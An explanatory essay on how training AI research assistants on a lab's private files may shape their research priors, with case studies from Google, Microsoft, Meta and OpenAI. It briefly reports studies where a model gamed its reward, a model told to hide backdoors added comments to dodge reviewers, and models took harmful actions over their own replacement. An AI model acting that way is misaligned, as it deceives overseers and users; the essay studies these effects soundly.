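# AI research assistants trained on one lab's private code and documents: what they inherit, and what it means for alignment research

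## What is a research prior, and how could a lab's private files shape one?

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use their own models for a growing share of their research, and some developers have started training models on their own unpublished code and documents. A model trained on one company's files can pick up a lot of useful knowledge, but it may also pick up that company's habits, including its opinions about which ideas are worth trying.

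This matters particularly for alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. In practice, a lot of the work involves finding out why models deceive people or cheat on tests, then training them not to.

### Why labs want AI to do alignment research

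Labs worry that if only humans work on alignment, models may improve faster than the methods for aligning them, because AI already helps to build new models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises this concern and adds that people may soon struggle to check the work of models smarter than themselves.

Anthropic tested the idea with nine agents, all copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. They had to find better ways of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model was no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried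 it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training setup, so some of the gain may have been specific to the small models in the test.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider set of problems to fix. The ten known failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of them, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing results and the humans couldn't. Still, Anthropic now says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

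Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who are critics of this plan, describe what a full version of it might look like in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Agents would start with experimental work such as writing code and designing tests. They would then help gather evidence that the next generation of agents is safe, and would take main responsibility for research once they outperform humans at all the relevant tasks.

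People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its AI agents write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) nonetheless reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. It also reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

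All of this is internal deployment, which means the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or instead of public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, because the narrow one leaves out models that a lab sells to customers and also uses for sensitive work like safety research. The broader definition is more useful for research assistants, meaning the models and agents that do research work inside a lab, because an assistant can affect a lab's research whether or not the public can also use it.

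### What a prior is

A prior is how likely someone thinks something is before they see new evidence. The idea comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this degree a credence, so someone who is 80% confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives how much new evidence should change that number.

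Suppose two research assistants at different labs are looking at the same alignment method. One gives it a 20% chance of working and the other gives it 80%. Both then see the same experimental result, which is four times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't.

Updating is easiest with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 4, which is 50%. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, which becomes 16 to 1, or about 94%.

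Neither assistant has made a mistake, since both applied the same rule to the same result. But the lab whose assistant is at 50% will probably run more tests, while the lab whose assistant is at 94% may start building on the method. The sceptical assistant would need two more independent results, each just as strong, to reach 94%.

Strong evidence will eventually bring the two assistants close to agreement, but weak evidence takes much longer. If the result were only 1.2 times as likely when the method works as when it doesn't, the sceptical assistant would move from 20% to about 23% and the other from 80% to about 83%. The sceptical one would need 23 such results to get from 20% to 94%.

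Priors probably matter more in alignment than in much other AI research, because the evidence is often harder to weigh. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Checking whether a model improved on a coding benchmark is fairly crisp, but deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a model's behaviour after release is fuzzy. It's hard to say whether the test results should shift the odds by a factor of 4 or 1.2.

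Priors also affect which evidence a lab collects. Suppose both labs run experiments only on ideas that their assistants rate above 30%. The optimistic lab tests the method and learns from the result, but the sceptical lab never tests it, so its estimate stays at 20%.

A research prior is a prior about a whole area of research. It covers which ideas an assistant rates as promising before it sees new evidence, which methods it treats as standard, and which worries it treats as settled. In human researchers, people in the industry call part of this "research taste". Researchers have to infer a language model's prior from its predictions and choices, because the model doesn't come with a readable list of percentages.

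Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured one part of a research prior by giving models pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and asking which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, about the same as guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77% right, even though every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off. On a smaller set of 45 pairs about language processing, the full system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9%.

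So researchers can measure a research prior and train one. But Wen and colleagues used published papers, and a lab's private files are a different kind of material.

### Three routes from the files to the assistant

A lab's private corpus is its unpublished code, code reviews, design documents, discussions, experiment logs and evaluations. It can include a lot that never appears in papers, such as failed experiments. Suppose a team tried a monitoring method on a small model two years ago, got poor results, and wrote in a design document that the method doesn't work. That note might save an assistant a week of wasted effort. It might also steer the assistant away from a method that would work on a larger model.

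The most direct way to build the corpus into an assistant is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a model fine-tuned on Google's internal engineering data for software engineering. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its outputs, so the effects can appear in any later task. A user has no document to check to find out where a particular judgement came from.

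Fine-tuning can matter more than general ability, at least for narrow predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much more capable model without this training.

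In retrieval, the lab gives the model documents to read at the time of use, without changing its weights. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic, where new data scientists give the coding agent Claude Code their entire codebase, and it finds the relevant documentation files and explains how the data systems fit together. OpenAI's internal data agent similarly searches Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion documents for information such as past incidents and the official definitions of metrics, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

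A user can in principle check what a model retrieved, so this route is easier to inspect than training, but the choice of documents still affects the answer. On 600 of Wen and colleagues' test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no retrieved papers, 38.8% with only the abstracts of relevant papers, and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Scores can fall below 50% because a model had to give the same answer with the two ideas in either order. The abstracts alone biased the model towards older ideas. A lab that feeds its assistant short summaries of past projects could conceivably have the same problem.

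The third route is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. When a lab writes both the tasks and the scoring measure, the scores reflect the lab's view of what good research looks like, even if nobody wrote that view down. For example, if a lab's measure of honesty only covers short conversations, the assistant will learn to favour methods that work in short conversations.

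Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when it correctly predicted the better idea, and reached 71.35%. Some of that result came from an earlier round of training on worked examples, which they added because reinforcement learning alone led the model to game the reward. Their task had a known right answer, but it's much harder to find out what labs' own training tasks reward. Labs produce these tasks in large numbers. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a frontier company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments.

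### From one lab's files to the whole field

These routes raise the worry that labs will drift apart over time. Private files shape an assistant's prior, which shapes the lab's research. Staff and agents then write that research back into the files, where the next assistant learns from it. Rivals and outsiders see little of this, so they have few chances to correct it. Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

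Software engineering provides direct evidence that training on private files changes what an assistant does. The evidence on research judgement comes from public papers, and other experiments show that training on documents can change what a model treats as true. Together, these findings make it pretty plausible that training on a lab's safety documents would change an assistant's views about safety research. This is an inference, which the studies of research judgement described here did not test.

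Evidence on whether priors steer research is mixed. When Anthropic ran its agents without giving each one a different starting point, they quickly settled on similar ideas, as one would expect if copies of the same model share a prior, and made much less progress. But Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not affect how well they did, and that agents exploring a broader range of ideas did not do better. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. That seems right when there is a clear score to aim at, as there was in both studies. A bad prior should be harder to escape on fuzzy questions, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

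The best evidence on research going back into the files is again about code. AI now writes or drafts over 75% of Google's code, according to a figure that Kini and colleagues cite. A model trained on a recent copy of that code would presumably learn in part from the output of earlier models, unless someone filters it out. Kini and colleagues exclude agent-generated data from their analysis and don't cover safety research.

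It is better established that outsiders see little of how companies use AI internally. Toner and colleagues conclude that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Part of the reason, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), is that releasing a model to customers produces signals outsiders can observe, while using it internally does not. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it.

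The idea that labs will drift apart is conjecture. They still train on much of the same public text and read the same papers, which makes their models more alike. Drifting apart also might not be bad. In the example of the two assistants, one lab keeps testing the method while the other starts building on it, and the field might benefit from having both happen at once, provided the labs share what they find. If the sceptical lab finds a flaw and keeps it private, the optimistic lab could go on building on a broken method.

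## Which developers train models on their own code and documents?

How much labs diverge will depend partly on how many of them train on private files. Google has published the most detailed account of such training. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has trained coding models on internal code and on Microsoft employees' use of its tools. Meta began recording how its staff use their computers, then suspended the programme. OpenAI has described agents that read its internal documents, which is different from training on them. Nearly all of these efforts concern software engineering and office work, not safety research.

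### What Google put into its model

Google built Gemini for Google, which Kini and colleagues described in May 2026, to change existing code, answer questions about internal systems and complete code as developers type. It's a software engineering tool, and the paper doesn't test it as an alignment research assistant.

Google keeps billions of lines of code in a single repository, and it built the model because much of that code depends on libraries and tools that exist nowhere else. A model trained only on public code would have no examples of them to learn from. The team therefore gathered about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of internal data in six categories.

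| Kind of data | What it contains | Share of sample mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code by Google developers, often with a section cut out for the model to fill in | 25% |
| Activity timelines | The tools developers used, the searches they ran and the documents they opened | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Bugs, failed builds, failed tests and style violations, with the edits that fixed them | 22% |
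| Changes | Code reviews and developer conversations, with the edits that followed | 20% |
| Knowledge | Technical documentation, design documents and an internal question-and-answer site | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Records of running systems, and edits that made code more efficient | 5% |

Kini and colleagues give these shares for illustration only, and the real ones may differ. Design documents, where engineers tend to record why they chose one approach over another, fall in a category with only a 5% share, though 5% of a trillion tokens is still 50 billion.

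A company's habits could get into a model through its code reviews. The team turned each resolved review comment into a training example containing the original code, the comment, and the code after the developer had addressed the comment. The model learns to predict the edit from the original code and the comment. Kini and colleagues write this as P(Δ | original code, instruction), where Δ is the difference between the old code and the new. Training counts only errors on the parts that changed, so the model gets no credit for copying the rest.

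Suppose a reviewer asks a developer to replace a public library with Google's own version, and the developer does it. A model trained on this edit learns to make the same replacement whether or not the reviewer was right, because training treats whatever edit resolved the comment as correct. Most reviewers are presumably right most of the time, but a model could learn a bad convention this way without anyone deciding to teach it.

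Other examples have a more objective check, which is whether the code builds. Google's code editor logs each session as a series of snapshots. If the code fails to build at snapshot 2 and builds at snapshot 5, the edits in between become an example of how to fix that error. This gave the team millions of examples without anyone labeling them. However, the same category includes fixes for violations of Google's style guide, whose rules are the company's own conventions.

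The activity timelines show what an engineer searched for and read before making a change, so they are probably the closest thing in the corpus to a record of how people at Google think through a problem. For older changes, the team also generated a plausible series of searches and reasoning steps leading to the final code.

The team had included those generated steps to improve the model's reasoning, but after later training the model was unexpectedly worse at calling software tools. Kini and colleagues conclude that the early data can set priors that conflict with later training. The priors here are formatting habits, not opinions about research, but the result is still a useful warning for a lab that expects a final round of training to correct whatever a model learned earlier.

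### How Google trained it

At first, the team trained a version of Gemini on the internal data after it had finished its general pretraining. The model got better at working on Google's existing code but much worse at other tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Its score on competitive coding problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%.

The team made two changes. First, they used mid-training, which is further training on new data that starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before general pretraining ended. Second, they used data replay, which mixes some of Gemini's original pretraining data with the internal data to help the model retain its older skills.

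| Model | Data science | Writing code from a description | Competitive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Continued training on internal data | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Mid-training with data replay | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

Together, the changes recovered most of the loss, but the competitive coding score was still 28% below Gemini's. These problems require writing a program from scratch, whereas most of Google's internal data is about changing existing code. Nobody has tested whether research assistants show a similar pattern, but they could plausibly become better at extending a lab's current projects and worse at starting new ones.

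Google's data was also uniform enough to cause a technical failure. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. During training on internal data, the router kept sending tokens to the same parts and dropped many others. The model's scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run, and the team had to change the routing.

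The team chose how much of each kind of data to use by trying different mixtures on smaller models and comparing their scores. Some tests checked whether code compiled and ran. Others measured how closely the model's answer matched what a Google developer had done, so models scored higher when they followed past practice.

After mid-training, the team moved to post-training, which prepares a model for its actual uses. They combined Gemini's usual post-training data with examples from Google's own tools. For instance, when a developer asked an earlier system to change some code, the tool logged the request, the model's answer, and whether the developer accepted, rejected or rewrote it. Experts reviewed these records before the team trained on them. The team also drew on conversations with internal chatbots and on database queries that employees had volunteered.

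### What the test with 29,000 developers found

In September 2025 Google ran a blind, randomised A/B test in which 29,000 of its developers used either Gemini for Google or ordinary Gemini over seven working days. Nearly all of the usage was of Gemini 2.5 Pro or its customised counterpart, which are now old models.

The customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of back-and-forth to do what developers wanted. Developers accepted about 4.5% more of its code, and submitted 11% to 14% more code changes that used the agent. Code survival, which is how much of the accepted code was still there when developers submitted their final version, was about 17% higher.

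The blinding wasn't perfect. Developers in the control group complained that the model had got worse, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. This suggests they were already used to it, which may have widened the gap a bit.

Code survival is also a slightly ambiguous measure, since code survives both because it works and because it looks like what Google's reviewers expect. If two versions of a function are equally correct but only one follows Google's conventions, the reviewer will probably ask for changes to the other. A version that follows a bad convention could even outlast a better version that breaks it.

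GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, optimising for how often developers accept a suggestion can favour many short, simple suggestions. After an early round of reinforcement learning, the model instead made its suggestions too long by adding too many comments. GitHub now looks at several measures together, including how much of the accepted code developers keep.

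Not all of Google's gain comes from conformity to reviewers' taste, though. Ordinary Gemini took many more turns than the customised model did to get Google's internal build rules and imports right, and code with the wrong import usually doesn't run. Google has also used the customised model to find and fix inefficient code. That project made over 6,400 changes, more than 99.5% of which succeeded in production, and Kini and colleagues estimate that it saves the equivalent of 500,000 processor cores per quarter.

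It is mostly good for an engineering tool to follow a company's existing practices, since thousands of people have to maintain the same code. The benefit is less clear in alignment research, where the lab's existing practices might need questioning.

Customising the model made it worse at some tasks outside Google's own work and better at others. Compared with ordinary Gemini, it scored 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects, and 6% lower on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. It scored 4% higher on abstract puzzles, 3% higher on graduate-level reasoning, and 5% higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues on GitHub.

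Kini and colleagues describe the model's general reasoning as preserved, which seems slightly overstated given the result on Humanity's Last Exam. But the paper reports only ratios, and a ratio can make a small change look large when the starting score is low. If ordinary Gemini got 20% of the questions right, a ratio of 0.84 would put the model's score at about 17%.

Kini and colleagues also don't compare training directly with retrieval, which they treat as outside the paper's scope. They say retrieval gives mixed results, depending on what the system finds and how it presents it. So the test shows that a customised Gemini beat an uncustomised one at Google, but not that a lab has to train on its files to get these benefits.

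Google seems to be relying more on models trained on its internal code, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Google hopes these models will speed up its own work and help it build better public models. It doesn't plan to release them, partly because they contain trade secrets, according to Heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. Outsiders therefore can't test them directly.

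### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft has said less than Google, but it appears to be doing something similar. Its subsidiary GitHub mid-trained the model behind Copilot's code completions on nearly 10 million repositories of public and internal code. GitHub doesn't say whose internal code it used or how much. Developers kept 20% more of the new model's suggested text than of the old model's, but GitHub changed several parts of the training at once, so the internal code may have had little to do with the improvement.

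GitHub said in an announcement about its data policy that it had spent the past year training models on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot. This data can include what a developer typed, the surrounding code, and whether the developer accepted or changed the answer. GitHub reports that acceptance rates went up in several programming languages as a result. It planned to add its own employees' data next.

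Microsoft's leaders apparently want to develop coding models using the company's proprietary code. The Information reports that they think they can do this, and that they see the roughly 100,000 software engineers who write that code as an advantage over rivals such as Anthropic and Cursor.

Unlike Gemini for Google, Copilot is available to anyone. If Microsoft's conventions shape the model, it could suggest them to developers at other companies, where they might not make sense. But GitHub also trains on data from individual Copilot users who haven't opted out, which should dilute any one company's habits.

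In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The company said its agents needed real examples of how people use computers, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

Employees were unhappy with the programme. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes staff asking how Meta would avoid capturing their health and financial information. When one asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that nobody could on a work laptop. Meta did not run the programme in Europe, where privacy law and worker protections rule it out.

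Meta paused its employee tracking programme on June 22 after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company see sensitive data* (2026). In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended after the leak and protests by workers.

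Meta's stated aim was to teach agents how to operate a computer, which is very different from teaching them research judgement. Clicks and keystrokes probably wouldn't have taught a model much about which research ideas look promising. Screenshots might have taught it a little more, if some happened to show an experiment log.

Meta has guidelines that restrict how engineers in one division use coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the agents' output might get into Meta's training data. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and Meta feared it could lead to a dispute with its partners. When engineers use these agents, their lab's private files can contain a lot of material from its rivals' models.

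### OpenAI's agents read the files

OpenAI has described retrieval, not training. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) gives more detail on the company's internal data agent, whose users include researchers. At the time, the agent ran on GPT-5.2, with the same tools that OpenAI offers to outside developers.

The agent needs company documents because OpenAI has around 70,000 datasets, and many of them look alike. For example, two tables might both seem to count ChatGPT users, but only one includes people who haven't logged in. To tell them apart, the agent searches past queries, experts' notes, the code that produces each table, and employees' messages and documents. It retrieves only the most relevant material for each question, and employees can query only data they already have permission to see.

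The agent also has a memory, where it can save an employee's correction for that person or for everyone. In one example, the agent spent over 22 minutes on a question about use of ChatGPT's image generator without memory, and under a minute and a half with it.

A saved correction can spread an assumption quickly. If somebody tells the agent to exclude logged-out users from a measure and saves this for everyone, colleagues may get the narrower number without having thought about the exclusion. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* gives a sense of how many people this could affect. But employees can read and edit the saved memories, unlike whatever a model has absorbed into its weights.

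OpenAI reportedly has another system with even broader access. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* describes a version that can search internal documents, Slack and employees' email to suggest who might have leaked a story. Again, the report doesn't say that OpenAI trained the model on this material.

Anthropic's *Model training notice* covers how the company trains Claude and how people's personal data can become part of that training. It is unclear whether Claude also learns from Anthropic's own files, such as its code reviews and research discussions.

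### How much of the work agents do

An assistant's prior matters more if the assistant does more of the research. Code is the easiest part to count, though companies count it differently. Platformer also reports the 75% figure for Google, but Heise cites a figure of about 50% from Google's chief financial officer. Heise adds that Anthropic claims to write almost all of its code with AI assistance. These figures aren't a reliable way to rank the two companies, because code that a person wrote with some assistance differs from code that an AI drafted.

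OpenAI has published more about research specifically. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than the human staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 hours for every human hour. The median researcher was by then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 each, according to OpenAI's September report.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. They now do more to help with technical problems and monitor experiments, while fewer researchers ask for help in one of the main channels staffed by colleagues. People still stepped in to steer agents at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

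According to OpenAI's November update, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400. Some of the improvement in success may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes.

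Infobae also gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. This isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 3.1 from August, which is the ratio of agents' time to human working time, so the two don't show that agent use nearly doubled.

Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 58% of analysis tasks, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A research prior could probably influence analysis the most, because an agent that expects a method to fail may read an unclear result as a failure. These figures don't measure how often that happens.

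OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pretraining said people had come up with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but only started working well after Codex suggested a change.

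Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models. OpenAI's staff were also spending more of their own time on safety and alignment, where documented work rose 77% between January and September. So by researchers' own accounts, AI has so far supplied few of the ideas behind OpenAI's safety work. These accounts could understate AI's influence, since people don't always remember which conversation gave them an idea. One researcher had no confidence that humans would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

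### Has any lab disclosed training on its safety discussions?

None of the company statements described above mentions training a model on internal discussions about AI safety. Those statements include Google's paper, GitHub's two announcements, Meta's explanation of its tracking programme and OpenAI's post about its data agent. A lab may have disclosed such training elsewhere, or could do it without telling anyone.

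The nearest thing is Google's "knowledge" category, which contains design documents and engineers' questions to internal experts. Kini and colleagues don't list safety research among its contents. But a company that collects its design documents in bulk could easily include some about safety evaluations or monitoring, particularly if the same teams keep all their documents in one place. The company would have to deliberately filter them out.

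## How does training on documents change what a model believes and proposes?

If a lab left its safety documents in the training data, its model would learn to predict them. The model could learn facts from them, such as which experiments failed, and adopt the lab's conventions, such as its usual choice of benchmark. Its judgement about which research is worth trying could also change, which would matter most for alignment. Experiments clearly show that models learn facts this way, and Google's coding model picked up conventions. The evidence on research judgement is more indirect because it comes mostly from tests of models' values and attitudes.

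### Predicting a mixture of private and public text

In pretraining and mid-training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if a lab's engineers keep writing that a method doesn't work, training makes the model more likely to predict that claim, even if the claim is wrong.

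When the training data mixes private and public text, a model predicts better if it can identify which kind a passage is. Suppose 10% of the training text is private, and a prompt containing an internal project name is 50 times as likely to appear in private text as in public text. The prompt raises the odds that the passage is private from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. An ideal predictor would give the private source that much weight when predicting what comes next.

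Now suppose the lab's staff recommend a certain monitoring method in 90% of the private passages on the subject, while public writers recommend it in 20% of theirs. The ideal predictor would recommend the method about 79% of the time after the internal-looking prompt, compared with 27% after a prompt that is equally common in both kinds of text. The lab's habits would appear mainly in work that looks internal, which is most of what a research assistant does. An outside tester who asked the model a textbook-style question might see very little of them.

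Real models only approximate this calculation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights to a traveller whose preferences the models had to infer from earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, a Gemma 2 model matched the ideal Bayesian recommendation about as often as chance. Standard fine-tuning on the travellers' real choices raised this to 69%, and training on the ideal recommendations raised it to 84%. Choosing flights differs from predicting text, but the result is a reason not to take the 85% too literally.

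Real models also carry what they learn from one context into another. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect weakened on questions further from the training material, but it still appeared on a separate test of gender bias. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its answers to control questions that should have stayed the same, while an 8-billion-parameter model's answers were more stable. So some of a lab's habits would probably show up in ordinary conversations too.

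### Learning facts

Training a model on documents that contain a false claim is one way to measure what documents teach it, since the model is unlikely to have learned the claim anywhere else. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves as if a claim were true in a wide range of contexts.

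In synthetic document fine-tuning, the researchers first describe a world in which the claim is true. A language model then comes up with types of document that might mention the claim, writes many examples of each, and revises them to be more realistic. Finally, the researchers train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

Training on documents led Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, to accept a wide range of false claims, but not the most absurd ones. Its beliefs weren't always consistent. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem. But when Wang and colleagues described both that law and the real inverse square law and asked which was more likely, it chose the correct one. A model can therefore act on a claim that it would reject if asked about it directly,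 so a lab can't rely on finding its assistant's assumptions by asking what it thinks.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold beliefs learned from synthetic documents. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. Without the web pages and a tag marking the synthetic documents, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions.

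The trained models used the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven after being taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most of the beliefs held up when Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also held up through four turns of debate with another model, although facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, extra time to think made almost no difference.

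Slocum and colleagues then tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the strictest test, the probes could still tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They failed on all the false facts about events after the model's knowledge cut-off and on three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods.

A lab's private claims resemble those plausible falsehoods. For example, an engineer's note that a monitoring method failed is believable, and no public text contradicts it, so a model should learn it fairly easily whether or not the engineer was right. But a lab's research outlook also includes larger systems of connected beliefs and beliefs about what is good. Slocum and colleagues, who studied isolated facts, note that both of these may behave differently.

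A lab is also unlikely to have 40,000 documents making the same point about one monitoring method, so a single pessimistic design document would probably have a much weaker effect than the documents in these experiments. An assumption repeated across thousands of code reviews and experiment plans is a closer match, but a private corpus still covers many subjects at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on one narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's internal activity that reveal the subject. Experiments on a single fact may therefore exaggerate the effect of training on a broad corpus.

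### Adopting conventions

The most direct evidence that models adopt a company's conventions is Google's customised model, which handled internal build rules and imports better than ordinary Gemini. A model can learn a convention that nobody wrote down, because predicting thousands of similar files means reproducing what they have in common. A coding model can learn to copy vulnerable code in the same way.

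Beliefs about how a company works can also affect what a model writes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide backdoors (secret ways into a program) in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it recognised the claim about reviewers as false when asked to consider it.

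In safety research, a convention might be the size of model a team tests first, or how many times it repeats an experiment before trusting the result. It is fairly safe to infer that the coding evidence applies to these choices, since researchers usually write them into the code that runs the experiment. An assistant that fills in the usual settings may be making a research decision that nobody on the team notices.

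### Changing judgements about what to try

It is harder to test whether training has changed a model's judgement, because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents and then fine-tuning both in the same way.

Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in subjects like art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

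The same could happen with research. Two labs' assistants might train on the same published experiments but draw different lessons from them, because each had already learned its own lab's explanation of why such experiments succeed or fail. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but their result is a good reason to take it seriously. The method also worked in an experiment closer to safety. Training on documents explaining how a model should think about its own replacement, then fine-tuning on examples, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, far lower than either step achieved alone.

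Labs' files also contain many informal reactions, such as a complaint that a project wasted a week. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied what models learn from such reactions. They wrote short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or being worthy. The replies almost never named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten models for every belief, using 343 replies per version.

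Before training, the models chose answers matching a given belief about 17% of the time on average. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points on types of question it had not covered, such as why something happened or what a person would do next. Training also changed the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models that had learned the "incapable" belief were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as their "capable" counterparts to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer correctly.

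An assistant trained on years of messages expressing discouragement about interpretability (research into how models work internally) might similarly become reluctant to propose interpretability projects, even if no message said to avoid them. But there are reasons to expect a weaker effect from real files. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as examples on a worksheet instead of as the model's own replies, the effect fell by roughly half or slightly less. Mixing in replies that expressed a different belief also weakened the effect, so a lab whose staff disagree openly might pass on less of any one attitude. And in one model, much of the shift was a general preference for certain answers, regardless of the situation.

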